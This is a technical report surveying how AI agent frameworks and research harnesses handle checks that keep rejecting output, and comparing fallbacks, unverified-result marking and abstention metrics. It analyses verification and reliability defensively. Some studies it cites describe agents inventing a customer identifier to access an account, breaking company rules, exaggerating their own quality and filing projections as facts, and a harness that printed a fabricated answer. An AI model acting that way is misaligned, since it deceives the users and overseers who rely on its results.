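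| Attempt limit K | A framework with this default | Steps exhausted | 20-step runs with an exhausted step | 50-step runs with an exhausted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pydantic AI | 4% | 56% | 87% |
| 3 | LlamaIndex | 0.8% | 15% | 33% |
| 4 | CrewAI | 0.16% | 3% | 8% |

If attempts are independent, the percentages show how much one extra attempt matters in a run with many steps. They don't predict users' results, because the frameworks apply these limits to different things, such as a tool call or a whole task.

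A single hard step can matter just as much. If one of the 20 steps has an acceptance rate of only 35%, the share of runs with an exhausted step at K = 3 rises from 15% to 38%. When all 20 steps are equally difficult, the first exhausted step comes after about nine accepted ones on average, so a harness that simply ends the run may throw away a lot of work.

### The options

Fallbacks differ in what the next step receives and in what the user learns about the failure:

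| Fallback | What the next step receives | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the last output | The last rejected result | Nothing |
| Accept the best-scored output | The rejected result with the highest score | Nothing |
| Lower the pass mark | A result that meets an easier test | Usually nothing |
| Continue with a logged warning | A rejected result | Nothing, unless the user reads the log |
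| Replan | A result from a new plan | Usually nothing, if the new plan works |
| Switch model | A result from another model | Sometimes which model answered |
| Raise an error | Nothing, unless other code handles the error | An error message, if the program displays it |
| Abstain | Nothing | That there is no answer, and ideally why |
| Hand over to a person | Whatever the person decides | That the agent needed help |

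An error goes to the surrounding program, which may handle it and continue without notifying anyone, whereas an abstention goes to the user. A logged warning helps developers find problems later, but if the rejected growth rate was wrong, the error is still silent for the manager who receives the business report.

### From stopping to returning the best attempt

DSPy, a framework for writing programs that call language models, once let programmers choose whether a program stopped or continued when its retries ran out. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two commands for this, Assert and Suggest. In the paper's main example, a program answers a question by searching twice, and each search query must be under 100 characters and different from the earlier ones. If a query breaks a rule, the model tries again with the failed query and an error message in its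 prompt.

Assert and Suggest both check a condition. If the condition holds, the program continues and the retry count returns to zero. If it fails and retries remain, the model retries and the count increases by one. The two commands differ only when the condition fails and no retries remain. Assert then raises an error and halts the program, while Suggest logs a warning, resets the count and runs the next part of the program. The default maximum was two retries, or K = 3.

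Suggest suits the rule about query length, because a query of 110 characters may still find the right page. Assert suits requirements that later steps depend on. In one experiment, the program had to write quizzes in JSON, a data format that other software can read. Assertions with retries raised the share of correctly formatted quizzes from 37.6% to 98.8%. For the remaining 1.2%, Assert would stop the program, while Suggest would pass on a quiz that the next program may be unable to read.

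DSPy no longer supports these assertions. Their replacements, BestOfN and Refine, score each attempt with a reward and stop at the first one that reaches a threshold. If none of the N attempts reaches it, BestOfN returns the one with the highest reward, according to DSPy's *Output Refinement*. Refine also generates feedback after each failed attempt except the last, and the documentation doesn't give a different rule for what it returns. The documentation doesn't mention either one adding a warning or mark to a result below the threshold.

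Returning the best attempt works well when the score measures a preference. One example in the documentation asks for a summary of about 75 words and sets a threshold that accepts 63 to 87 words. If the closest of 50 attempts has 90 words, returning it does little harm.

When a requirement is yes-or-no, the highest-scoring attempt may be no better than the others. In another example, a judge decides whether a statement about Belgium's capital is factual, and the reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the judge rejects all three attempts, they all score 0, and the program still receives one of them.

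A developer who replaces Assert with Refine may therefore turn a visible failure into a silent one. The replacements' fail_count setting doesn't prevent this, because it limits how many errors the program can encounter during attempts, not how many results can score below the threshold. To restore Assert's behaviour, the developer can test the returned result again and raise an error if it fails.

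### Lowering the pass mark

A harness can also make the check easier to pass as attempts run out. *CHOPS* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer-service agent for an organisation that runs simulated physics competitions. One model decides what information a request needs, and a second proposes an answer or a command that changes a user's record. A third model, the verifier, scores the proposal from 1 to 10 and gives reasons. If the score is too low, the process starts again with those reasons in the prompt.

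To keep responses fast, CHOPS allows five rounds and lowers the pass mark by the same amount each time. If every round fails, a model chooses among the earlier answers. The results for 206 requests show how the accuracy of final answers changed with the number of rounds:

| Round in which CHOPS finished | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 3 | 98% |
| 2 | 23 | 4 | 85% |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 75% |
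| 4 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 36% |

Few requests reached the later rounds, but the overall decline fits the earlier calculation that a late pass is less trustworthy. If CHOPS had sent a person the 11 requests that reached round five, it would have handled the other 195 with 95% accuracy, instead of all 206 with 92%.

The verifier accepted 8% of the wrong answers in the first round, 18% in the second and 27% in the third. Over the same rounds, the share of right answers it accepted fell from 90% to 77% and then 64%. The lower pass mark may explain part of the rise in accepted wrong answers, but it should also have let more right answers through. The remaining requests were probably harder to judge as well as harder to answer.

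CHOPS therefore relaxes its check when a pass has become weaker evidence. That may be reasonable for questions about how to use a website, where a slow reply is annoying and the user can ask again. It is riskier for commands that change someone's record, and the paper doesn't describe a stricter schedule for them.

If the final model chooses among all the earlier answers instead of keeping the last, it can recover a right answer that the verifier rejected. In five cases, the verifier rejected a right answer and the next attempt was wrong. Shi and colleagues do not report how often the final model then chose the right answer.

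### Asking the user to change the rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets the user decide whether to relax a requirement. It combines GPT-4 with a model checker, a program that tests every state a plan passes through against formal rules. GPT-4 extracts the rules from the user's request, and the user confirms them and sets how strict each one is. A plan that breaks a hard rule is invalid, but if it breaks only soft rules, VeriPlan treats it as valid and notifies the user.

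In VeriPlan, GPT-4 has three attempts to write a valid plan, and a model checker reports any broken rules to GPT-4 and the user. If the third attempt fails, VeriPlan prompts the user to change or relax the rules before it tries again. This also lowers the standard a plan must meet, but the user knows this and chooses which requirement to give up.

The user may still give up a requirement for no good reason. In the main example, a counsellor has to take three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room. Hospital safety rules allow the counsellor to escort only one at a time, and the second relative can't be alone with either of the others. After several failed attempts, the user relaxes the one-at-a-time rule to let the counsellor escort two people together.

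But the problem can be solved under the original rules, so nobody has to break the hospital's rule. It matches the old puzzle about a farmer who has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The counsellor takes the second relative across first, goes back for the first, and brings the second back to the waiting room. The counsellor then takes the third across and finally returns for the second.

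When the retries ran out, GPT-4 had failed to find a plan, but one might still have existed. In a case this small, a conventional planning program could check for one before the system asks anyone to relax a rule. Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people and report that it improved participants' ratings of the plans' quality and the system's usability, but these ratings do not measure how often users relax a rule unnecessarily.

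### Escalation ladders

Another model or a new plan may get past the step without relaxing any requirements. If a second model succeeded on half the steps that the first model fails three times, the share of 20-step runs with an unresolved step would fall from 15% to about 8%. Jiang and colleagues found that different models get stuck on different questions, so a second model may help more than a fourth attempt by the first, though the second model's results still need checking.

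Pydantic's *Retries* describes how Pydantic AI can fall back to another model. When one model is unavailable or a check rejects its response, the framework can send the same request to the next model in a list. The final response records which model answered and which attempts failed before it. A later step or a person can use this record to decide how closely to examine the result. If every model fails, the framework raises an error.

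Replanning also needs a fallback. VeriMAP, for example, writes a new plan when a subtask runs out of attempts, but stops after five replans.

An escalation ladder puts several fallbacks in order and moves to the next when one fails. Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *RegenHarness*, use different ladders for different failures of a robot:

- If the robot can't find its target, it looks again and then changes its viewpoint.
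- If it makes no progress, it replans its route and then switches to another way of doing the step.
- If an action is unsafe, it stops safely and then hands over to a person.

Every recovery action counts against both a budget for its type and a total budget. The harness can also forbid the robot to repeat a failed action without new evidence. When the budget runs out, the harness has to escalate or end the task.

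RegenHarness also controls what later steps can rely on by keeping the robot's observations separate from facts that have passed a check. A result that fails its check, or that the evidence can't confirm or rule out, stays out of the accepted facts. The harness can keep a failed result for inspection without counting it as progress. In the main demonstration, a four-legged robot successfully inspected a warehouse and reported back, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the ladders work when a step keeps failing.

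AWS's guide *Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* likewise recommends matching the response to the type of failure. If a tool keeps failing, the agent can try another tool, and if the model's output keeps failing validation, the harness can change the prompt. When retries run out, the guide recommends a fallback or human review instead of ending the run.

The guide's stated benefit is high availability, meaning that the service keeps working. A service can keep working and still return a wrong growth rate, so before using a fallback that returns a result, a developer should ask whether that result has passed the original check.

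Trying other fallbacks before human review can save staff time. If a system does 1,000 runs a day, each with a 20-step plan, and 0.8% of the steps run out of retries, about 160 steps a day would go to a person. At five minutes each, they would take more than 13 hours a day to review. A second model that resolved half of these steps first would halve that time.

### Which fallback a developer gets by default

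In LlamaIndex, a framework for building agents from connected steps, the entire workflow fails by default when a step's last attempt fails. The standard retry policy allows three attempts, five seconds apart, according to LlamaIndex's *Error handling*. Developers can write a handler that instead ends the run with a result, sends it to another step or raises a different error. By default, the handler can send the same line of work for recovery only once, which prevents an endless loop between a failing step and its fallback.

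LlamaIndex's retry policy retries a step only when the step's code raises an error. If a step returns the wrong growth rate without an error, LlamaIndex continues, so any check on the rate has to raise an error when it fails. In one example in the documentation, the handler returns the name of the failed step and the error. In another, it returns only a field called "fallback" with the value true, which would give a user very little information.

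Pydantic AI allows one retry for each tool and one for the final answer. If the retry also fails, it raises an error called UnexpectedModelBehavior. But Pydantic warns that a tool's retry count returns to zero whenever the tool succeeds. A tool that fails every second time therefore never runs out of retries. If a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the invented name gets its own retries, and so does any other name the model invents. A limit on total model requests, 50 by default, can end such a run.

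Retries in other layers can also delay the fallback. In one of Pydantic's examples, the agent can make three requests for a final answer. The software that contacts the model provider tries each request three times, and the network layer tries each of those attempts twice. A developer who expects three requests could get 18. With a ten-second timeout on each, the fallback might not start for three minutes. The documentation recommends letting only one of the lower layers retry.

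Narrative, a data platform, sets a much higher limit. If the model's final answer doesn't fit the required format, the platform sends it back to the model with an explanation and allows ten retries. If all 11 attempts fail, the run ends with an error whose name indicates that the retries ran out. This lets a program distinguish this failure from others, such as a lost connection.

Flowable, a platform for automating business processes, lets the developer choose what happens when a model's output breaks a rule. The process can raise an error, log a warning and continue with the output, or reject the output and continue without it. When it rejects an output, it records a reason and a flag that later steps can read.

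The fallback can also depend on which limit the agent reaches. In CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, a developer can attach a check called a guardrail to a task. If the output fails the check, the agent receives the error and retries up to three times by default, according to CrewAI's *Tasks*. A copy of CrewAI's test code on Glama shows that when the retries run out, the framework raises an error containing the guardrail's last message.

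CrewAI also limits how many rounds an agent can spend on a task, whether or not a guardrail has rejected anything. At that limit, the agent gives its "best answer", according to CrewAI's *Overview of an Agent*. In the forum thread *How to deal with failing tasks?*, a user of an earlier version described writing a tool that always failed and expecting the program to stop with an error. Instead, the agent reached its limit, and CrewAI asked it for a final answer and reported the task as done.

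Newer versions of CrewAI stop the task with an error if an agent calls the same tool with the same input and gets the same result five times. An agent that reaches its round limit before then, or changes its input slightly each time, can still end by giving its best answer.

LangChain's older agents stop after 15 steps by default, according to LangChain's *max_iterations*. They can then return a fixed message that the agent has stopped, which is the standard setting in LangChain's *Max Iterations*, or ask the model for one last answer. In the documentation's example, an agent keeps calling a tool named Jester and gets only error messages. With the standard setting, the user learns that the agent stopped, whereas the model's last answer is that Jester is the tool to use for the question. That reads like a real answer but contains nothing useful.

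A developer should therefore test each limit separately, by making a check reject every attempt and then by making a tool fail until the agent runs out of rounds. The table compares the systems' behaviour:

| System | Attempt limit | Fallback | Is the output marked as unverified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSPy Assert (no longer supported) | 3 by default | Raises an error and halts | No output |
| DSPy Suggest (no longer supported) | 3 by default | Continues with the rejected output | Only in the log |
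| DSPy BestOfN and Refine | Set by the developer | Return the best-scored attempt | No mark documented |
| CHOPS | 5, with a falling pass mark | A model chooses among earlier answers | No mark described |
| VeriPlan | 3 | Asks the user to change the rules | Yes, the user sees the broken rules |
| RegenHarness | Set for each task | Escalates, then stops or hands over to a person | Kept out of the accepted facts |
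| LlamaIndex | 3 by default | Fails the workflow, unless a handler takes over | Depends on the handler |
| Pydantic AI | 2 by default | Raises an error | No output |
| Narrative | 11 | Ends the run with a named error | No output |
| CrewAI, failed guardrail | 4 by default | Raises an error | No output |
| CrewAI, round limit | Set for each agent | Gives a best answer | No mark documented |
| LangChain's older agents, standard setting | 15 steps for the whole run | Returns a fixed stop message | No answer |
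| LangChain's older agents, alternative setting | 15 steps for the whole run | Asks the model for a final answer | No mark in the documented example |

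## What happens when rejected output is let through

Several of the fallbacks in the last table pass on a result that the check has just rejected. This can be reasonable because checks are sometimes wrong, so a harness that discards every rejected result will discard some good ones.

### How often a rejected result is right

A right result fails the check with probability p(1 − t), and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)(1 − a). The share of rejected results that are right is therefore

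p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

With a = 0.2, this gives very different answers for different steps and checks:

| Situation | p | t | Rejected results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.8 | 0.95 | 20% |
| Hard step | 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.6% |
| Ordinary step, over-strict check | 0.8 | 0.6 | 67% |

A rejection multiplies the odds that a result is right by (1 − t)/(1 − a). On the ordinary step, those odds fall from 4 to 1 in favour to 4 to 1 against. The over-strict check only halves them, so a result it rejects is still twice as likely to be right as wrong. Letting output through is defensible when the check is less reliable than the step it checks.

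A check can catch almost all wrong results and still be weak in this sense, because it also rejects many right ones. The Universal Verifier passed only 1% of failed runs but rejected 32% of successful ones. If 80% of the runs it judged were successful, 56% of the runs it rejected would be successful ones.

The formula applies to the last of three rejected attempts only if every step is equally difficult. In the earlier mixture of easy steps (p = 0.95) and hard ones (p = 0.2), 7.8% of the results that the check rejects on the first attempt are right. On the third attempt, 1.7% of the rejected results are right, because nearly all the steps that reach a third attempt are hard.

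Repeated rejection can also mean that the check is broken and its verdict has nothing to do with the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives two examples, a test suite that times out on an overloaded machine and a judge that receives only part of the change it has to review.

Suppose the check is broken in this way on 2% of steps and then rejects everything. On the ordinary step, a working check rejects all three attempts only 0.8% of the time, so broken checks would cause about 72% of exhaustions, and the last attempt would be right in 63% of all exhaustions. On the hard step, a working check does so 19% of the time, so broken checks would cause only a tenth of exhaustions, and the last attempt would be right in about 5% of them all. Three rejections on a step that the model nearly always gets right are therefore a reason to inspect the check.

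The harness could first rerun the check on the same result. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, this is legitimate only if a record shows that the environment changed while the result and the check stayed the same. A harness that just reruns a check until it passes will accept results that passed by luck.

### Weighing a right result against a wrong one

Let q be the chance that the rejected result is right, V the value of delivering a right result, and H the harm of delivering a wrong one, both compared with delivering nothing. Letting the result through pays on average if qV is greater than (1 − q)H, or

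q / (1 − q) > H / V.

On the ordinary step, delivering a rejected result is worthwhile only if a right result does more than four times as much good as a wrong one does harm. On the hard step, it has to do about 37 times as much. With the over-strict check, delivering the result is worthwhile even if a wrong one does almost twice as much harm as a right one does good.

A rejected draft of a paragraph might save the manager ten minutes of writing if it is good and waste one minute of reading if it is bad, so it is worth passing on from the ordinary step but not from the hard one. When a growth rate goes straight into a published report, a false one probably does more harm than a correct one does good, so a rejected rate could be worth delivering only in the case of the over-strict check.

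If a person could do the step correctly at a cost of F, the alternative to letting the rejected result through is asking that person, rather than having no result. Letting it through is cheaper only if (1 − q)(V + H) is less than F. If F is $5, as in the earlier example, V + H must be below $6.25 for the ordinary step and below $15 with the over-strict check.

A benchmark can leave the harm out of this calculation. *Veritas* (2026) describes a harness in which agents write verifiers for benchmark tasks. The harness tests each new verifier, and if the verifier crashes or passes a solution known to be wrong, the agent gets one chance to repair it. If the repaired version also fails, the harness delivers the original. If the agent's process crashes, the harness delivers whatever verifier is on disk, as long as the file isn't empty.

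*Veritas* scores a missing verifier as an error, so delivering a bad one makes the harness's score little worse than delivering none. In a live system, a verifier that accepts known mistakes could do more damage than having no verifier, because later steps would rely on its verdicts.

### What forcing an action through achieved

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a harness that carries out a rejected action when the retries run out. It used 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, 50 for an airline and 115 for a shop. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted every task three times with each of three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs.

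One design had no checks. In the other two, the model made a plan, proposed an action and then judged the proposal in a separate call. One judge also had the company's rules in its instructions, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. After a rejection, the agent read the judge's reason and tried again. After three rejections in a row, the harness carried out the last proposal anyway so the conversation could continue.

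A script then searched every run for broken rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the percentage completed without breaking a rule in brackets:

| Model and tasks | No checks | Checks | Checks with the company's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 (0.0) | 25.3 (0.7) | 23.3 (0.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 (0.0) | 20.0 (0.0) | 21.5 (0.6) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 (0.7) | 26.0 (5.3) | 25.3 (4.7) |
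| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 (2.6) | 5.5 (4.4) | 5.5 (2.9) |

The checks hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed. They raised GLM-4-9B's share of safe successes on airline tasks to about 5%, but nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes still broke a rule. The designs with checks used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the one without, although some of those tokens were used for planning.

These results are hard to reconcile with the study's finding that the judge intercepted 94.1% of the non-compliant actions GPT-OSS-20B proposed in the shop. Forced actions can't explain the difference, because they occurred in only 28 runs across the whole experiment.

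The judge's instructions may explain more of it. They required the judge to approve any search for a customer's records, but the most common violation in the shop was an invented identifier. In one run without checks, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345 and gained access to an account. A judge following its instructions would have approved that search.

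The harness forced an action through in 28 runs, and one of them completed its task. When Sah and colleagues rescored the runs as if the harness had stopped at the third rejection, the success rate changed for only one combination of model, tasks and design. It fell from 21.4% to 21.2%, a difference of one run.

Forcing actions through therefore gained almost nothing, but the study doesn't show how much harm it did. Its measure of unsafe success counts a broken rule only if the task also succeeds, so it would not include a forced action that cancelled the wrong order in one of the 27 failed runs. Some of the failures were probably harmless, but if all 27 had done harm, the policy would have done more good than harm only if the benefit of the one success was more than 27 times the average harm.

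Sah and colleagues argue that raising the limit to five or ten attempts would have made little difference. Of the 2,414 series of rejections, more than 95% ended after one rejection. In the 28 runs that reached the limit, the judge gave the same reason for all three rejections, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the agent was stuck in a loop.

A faulty judge would produce the same pattern, though, and the researchers acknowledge that their judges sometimes confused permitted identity searches with changes to a customer's data. The agents also ran at temperature zero, which makes them more likely to repeat themselves. The study did not test a higher limit, a fresh start or a different model for the last attempt.

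One success in 28 is also a small sample, compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 18%. It is a success rate for whole tasks, not an estimate of q, because a rejected action could have been right in a run that failed for another reason. Larger models might recover from rejections more often.

### Answers that no agent wrote

In those 28 runs, the agent had at least proposed the action. A harness can also deliver an answer that no agent produced. Wang and colleagues, who traced the origins of faults in 95 failed runs, searched the text of 184 failed runs in a public collection and found that this had happened.

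Of these runs, 58 came from Magentic-One, a team of agents in which an orchestrator directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the experiment's script then printed a "final answer" of its own. The other 126 runs in the collection came from a different system, and none ended this way.

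Human annotators labeled each failure in the collection with the agent responsible. In the 25 runs where the harness wrote the answer, they blamed the orchestrator in four and another agent, usually the web surfer, in 21. Those labels aren't necessarily wrong, since some of the agents may have made real mistakes before the crash. But a developer who relied on them could work on improving the web surfer and never notice that the harness was hiding a crash.

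The search matched fixed text, so the count doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how common such answers are in general or whether any are right.

### How an unmarked result spreads

Once a rejected growth rate is in the workbook, the step that redraws the charts will probably use it like any other number. Wang and colleagues found that agents kept and reused faulty information in 74 of their 95 failed runs. Typically, a false belief in one agent's notes went to another agent, which acted on it.

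Later steps might detect a problem that hasn't been flagged. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this by interfering with the tools that six models used on 24 multi-step tasks. Sometimes a tool returned an error, such as a timeout. At other times it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20–60% or a list with an item missing.

The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an error but only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so they may have caught some of the wrong values by chance. When Kraishan instructed two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was as expected, their detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

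A rejected result that is passed on unmarked resembles Kraishan's wrong values, because it arrives in the expected format with no error message. The failed check is visible to the harness, but the next agent has to infer the failure from the content.

That is harder if the next agent can't see anything else. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times and delayed, dropped or damaged many of the messages between them. About 21% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate signal. The share was 76% when the fault removed part of a message's content.

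How the agents were arranged mattered more than which model they used. Under these faults, one arrangement still completed 53% of its tasks, mainly because its agents could often get the same evidence another way. Two arrangements that usually lacked an alternative completed about 3%. For the business report, this suggests letting the agent that writes the paragraph read the source workbook as well as the growth rate from the previous step.

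### Marking a result as unverified

The harness can attach the check's verdict to the result it passes on. Cao and Dou (2026) tested something close to this in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They took claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted and sent each through a chain of five agents. Every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none had new evidence to verify it with.

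In one version, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other, it received a record with separate fields for the claim, whether evidence supported it, its source, the evidence itself and its history. The table shows the results after the fifth agent:

| Chain | What the agents passed on | Summaries that kept the claim's meaning | Share of content that was unsupported additions |
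|---|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout | Text only | 63% | 31% |
| Same model throughout | Record | 97% | 2% |
| Five different models | Text only | 31% | 59% |
| Five different models | Record | 96% | 3% |

The record prevented most of the embellishment, but it did not make any claim more likely to be true. The experiment didn't test the support label separately from the rest of the record, so a dedicated field for the claim may have encouraged the agents to copy it regardless of the label. All five models were small, with about four to eight billion parameters.

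The agents were less reliable at copying the record. In the chain of different models, Mistral 7B copied all the record's fields correctly in 64.6% of cases. If each agent kept a mark 95% of the time and nothing restored it, the mark would survive 20 steps only 36% of the time. The harness should therefore store the mark outside the model's output and reattach it at every step. Wang and colleagues warn that a summary can otherwise turn "not checked" into "verified".

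An agent shouldn't grade its own work either. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated a system that gave each task to whichever of ten agents claimed the highest quality. Three agents exaggerated, so they got all the work, and the average quality was 0.55, compared with 0.68 when the system chose at random. In tests with other settings, trusting the claims was worse than choosing at random in only ten of 36 cases, so the effect depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much.

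Prakash's proposed protocol labels a result as unverified or as verified by the agent itself, another agent, a tool or a person. It also lets whoever assigns a task decide what happens if the result breaks the agreed limits. Under the strict setting, the system returns an error with the rejected output attached as a partial result, so the work is available for inspection but isn't presented as finished. Under the lenient setting, the system accepts the output and logs the violation.

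The label "unverified" is still too vague for a rejected result, because it could also describe one that nobody checked. With the ordinary step, an unchecked result is right 80% of the time and a rejected one 20%. A useful label would therefore record whether a check ran, which property it tested, the verdict and the attempt number. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its rules for classifying agents' checks. Under those rules, confirming that a file exists supports only the claim that it exists, and output that visibly contradicts a requirement counts as an error even if the agent overlooks it.

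Such records also help people who later use the result. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes shared knowledge bases in which agents filed projections as measured facts, and readers could not tell the two apart. In one case, the agents inflated a metric by counting a model's hedged answers as positive evidence. An audit could find the bad numbers afterwards because each experiment's entry recorded where it came from.

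Marking can also be simple. While building the dataset in *WorkflowPerturb* (2026), the researchers had a program regenerate items that failed its checks. Four items of one type kept failing, so the researchers corrected them by hand and flagged them as manually written in the published data.

### What later steps may do with a marked result

Marking a rejected result changes the outcome only if something acts on the mark. Some designs, such as RegenHarness, avoid relying on a mark by keeping rejected results away from later steps. *AstronOS* (2026), a system for running long tasks, may keep a record of the attempt but leaves the rejected result out of its shared state. The judge in *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) has to answer from the evidence it already has once it reaches its limit on calls or context. That answer still has to pass the same checks as any other, and if the budget runs out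 without an acceptable answer, the report contains an explicit error.

If later steps use a marked result, everything they derive from it needs the mark too. For example, a chart that uses an unverified growth rate can pass its own check by matching the workbook, but that doesn't verify the rate. Only a new check of the rate itself, or a person's approval, should remove the mark.

Marks that spread this way could soon cover most of a long plan, and people may then start to ignore them. A harness can limit this by restricting what marked steps are allowed to do. The agent could still draft the chart and slides with the unverified rate, because both are easy to change, but the harness would refuse to send the email until someone had confirmed the rate. This keeps H small in the decision rule while the result is in doubt, so the harness can let more rejected work through without it reaching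 the manager with no warning.

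## Declining to answer, and measuring a system that can

A system that has run out of retries can also deliver nothing and explain why. If the agent can't confirm March's growth rate and reports this, the manager can look up the figure, ask a colleague or send the report without it. If the agent delivers 8% when the right figure is 20%, the manager has no reason to do any of these things.

A stated failure is just as useful to a program, which can respond by trying another source, whereas it would process a wrong number exactly like a right one. *VReAct* therefore argues that other software can build on an agent only if the agent can decline. In its design, an abstention includes the level that failed and the evidence the check examined. Work that already passed stays available, so a coding agent could report that its second edit failed and still return the first.

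Declining lowers the yield, the share of tasks for which the system delivers a result. Suppose one system never declines and gets 85 of 100 reports right and 15 wrong. Another gets 75 right and 3 wrong, and declines 22. The second system produces 12 fewer wrong reports but also 10 fewer right ones. If a right report saves the manager an hour and each declined report takes ten minutes to deal with, the second system is better only if a wrong report wastes more than about 68 minutes of the manager's time. A wrong figure in a published report could easily waste that much, but one in a rough draft might not.

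An over-strict check increases the number of correct answers lost to abstention. The Universal Verifier, for example, rejected about a third of successful runs. A check can also be too lenient, like the gates of a data-analysis agent in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026). These gates examine each database query before it runs and then test the result, for instance for impossible values. They rejected none of 140 correct queries, so their true false-rejection rate is probably below about 2%. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in the validation set.

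Handovers also take up people's time. In the opinion piece *Why AI should read every number twice*, Oberoi (2026), a technology company's co-founder, writes that teams using AI to read scanned documents either have someone check every value by eye, which uses up most of the time saved, or check none. Abstention offers a middle course if the system hands over the doubtful values and few others. If most of those values turn out to be correct, reviewers may start approving them without looking properly.

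### A pilot with five designs

The pilot in *VReAct*, from September 2026, compared five designs on questions that require an agent to combine four facts. Each question usually came with 20 paragraphs, about four of which contained the evidence, and the agent could search the paragraphs or read one in full. Every design used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, at temperature zero. The pilot had only five questions, and most designs attempted each one twice, for 47 runs in all:

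| Design | Runs | Correct | Abstained | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gates and loop control, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gates, loop control and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Gates, loop control, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The two unchecked designs never gave an answer. In the first round, every run reached the 12-step limit and is listed in the table as an abstention. In the second round, the researchers removed that limit, and the agents called the same tool over and over until they hit the model provider's token limit.

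The checked design without a planner answered in eight of its ten runs. Its second round repeated the first exactly, so it answered four questions and declined one. The declined question must be the one about Sebastian Cabot, which no design solved. *VReAct* reports that the checked design with a planner also repeated its first round exactly, which is hard to reconcile with one right answer in ten runs, because a repeated right answer would count twice.

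The gates' 24 rejections led to eight corrections, and the judges' three led to one. A correction here means the retry gave a different result that the checks accepted. The new result didn't have to be right, so some corrections may have replaced one wrong intermediate result with another.

In the last design, the judge rejected every plan for lacking guarantees that no plan could give, so writing a new plan didn't help. When the planning attempts ran out, the harness gave the agent each question as a single task, and the agent answered four of the five. In two more runs without this judge, the agent carried out its plan and gave no answer.

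The judge's objection was mistaken, but it improved the system's performance by triggering the fallback. The fallback helped because planning worked badly in this pilot. Across all the checked designs, runs with a plan took 15.6 steps on average, compared with 10.9 for runs without one, and succeeded far less often.

*VReAct* acknowledges that the guards, or loop-control rules, may explain the checked designs' advantage. The guards caught repeated actions, ended a run after several unreadable replies, and shortened long tool results. The plain agents had no guards and failed by repeating the same call, so the guard against repetition alone might have prevented those failures. The researchers plan to test gates and guards separately.

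The pilot also couldn't test whether checks prevent silent errors, because no design gave a wrong final answer. The checked designs abstained only when the agent had produced no answer, and a step limit with a fixed message could have reported that too. Even if the 13 answers had been independent, getting all of them right would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 20%.

In informal runs with two larger models, the plain agents did finish, but sometimes gave fluent wrong answers to the harder questions. A judge rejected some of these after every gate had passed them. Judges may therefore matter more with stronger models than the pilot's count of eight corrections to one suggests.

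### What to count

Accuracy alone can't describe a system that may decline. *VReAct* divides runs into correct answers, silent errors and abstentions, whose shares add up to one. The yield is the share of correct answers plus the share of silent errors, and the accuracy of delivered results is the share of correct answers divided by the yield. For the two systems that update reports:

| | Never declines | May decline |
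|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 75% |
| Silent error | 15% | 3% |
| Abstention | 0% | 22% |
| Yield | 100% | 78% |
| Accuracy of delivered results | 85% | 96% |

A system can push the last figure close to 100% by declining nearly everything, so that figure means little without the yield. The shares should also include every run that started. The pilot calculated its rates from only the 37 runs that didn't crash, a method that would make a system that crashes on hard tasks look better than it is. A crash can count as an abstention if the user receives an error message, but it is a silent error if the harness returns a wrong answer of its own instead.

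Deciding which results are correct requires a stricter test than the harness's own check. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarised industrial shift logs. Every summary was valid JSON, so the system would have had a perfect yield under a format check, but no summary met the requirements of the dashboards and staff that depended on it.

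An evaluation should report the exhaustion rate as both the share of steps that run out of retries and the share of runs with at least one such step. This rate differs from the abstention rate because a fallback may still deliver something, and because a system may decline for other reasons, such as missing permission. The evaluation should also report the accuracy of fallback results separately. In CHOPS, for example, answers from the last round were far less accurate than the rest.

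Yield also shows whether extra checks produce more right results or only remove wrong ones. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, from November 2026, describes a benchmark of six layers that developers add to make a model's output more reliable. In that benchmark, voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. Deterministic checks did better than paid models, and the initial data extraction limited the whole pipeline's yield.

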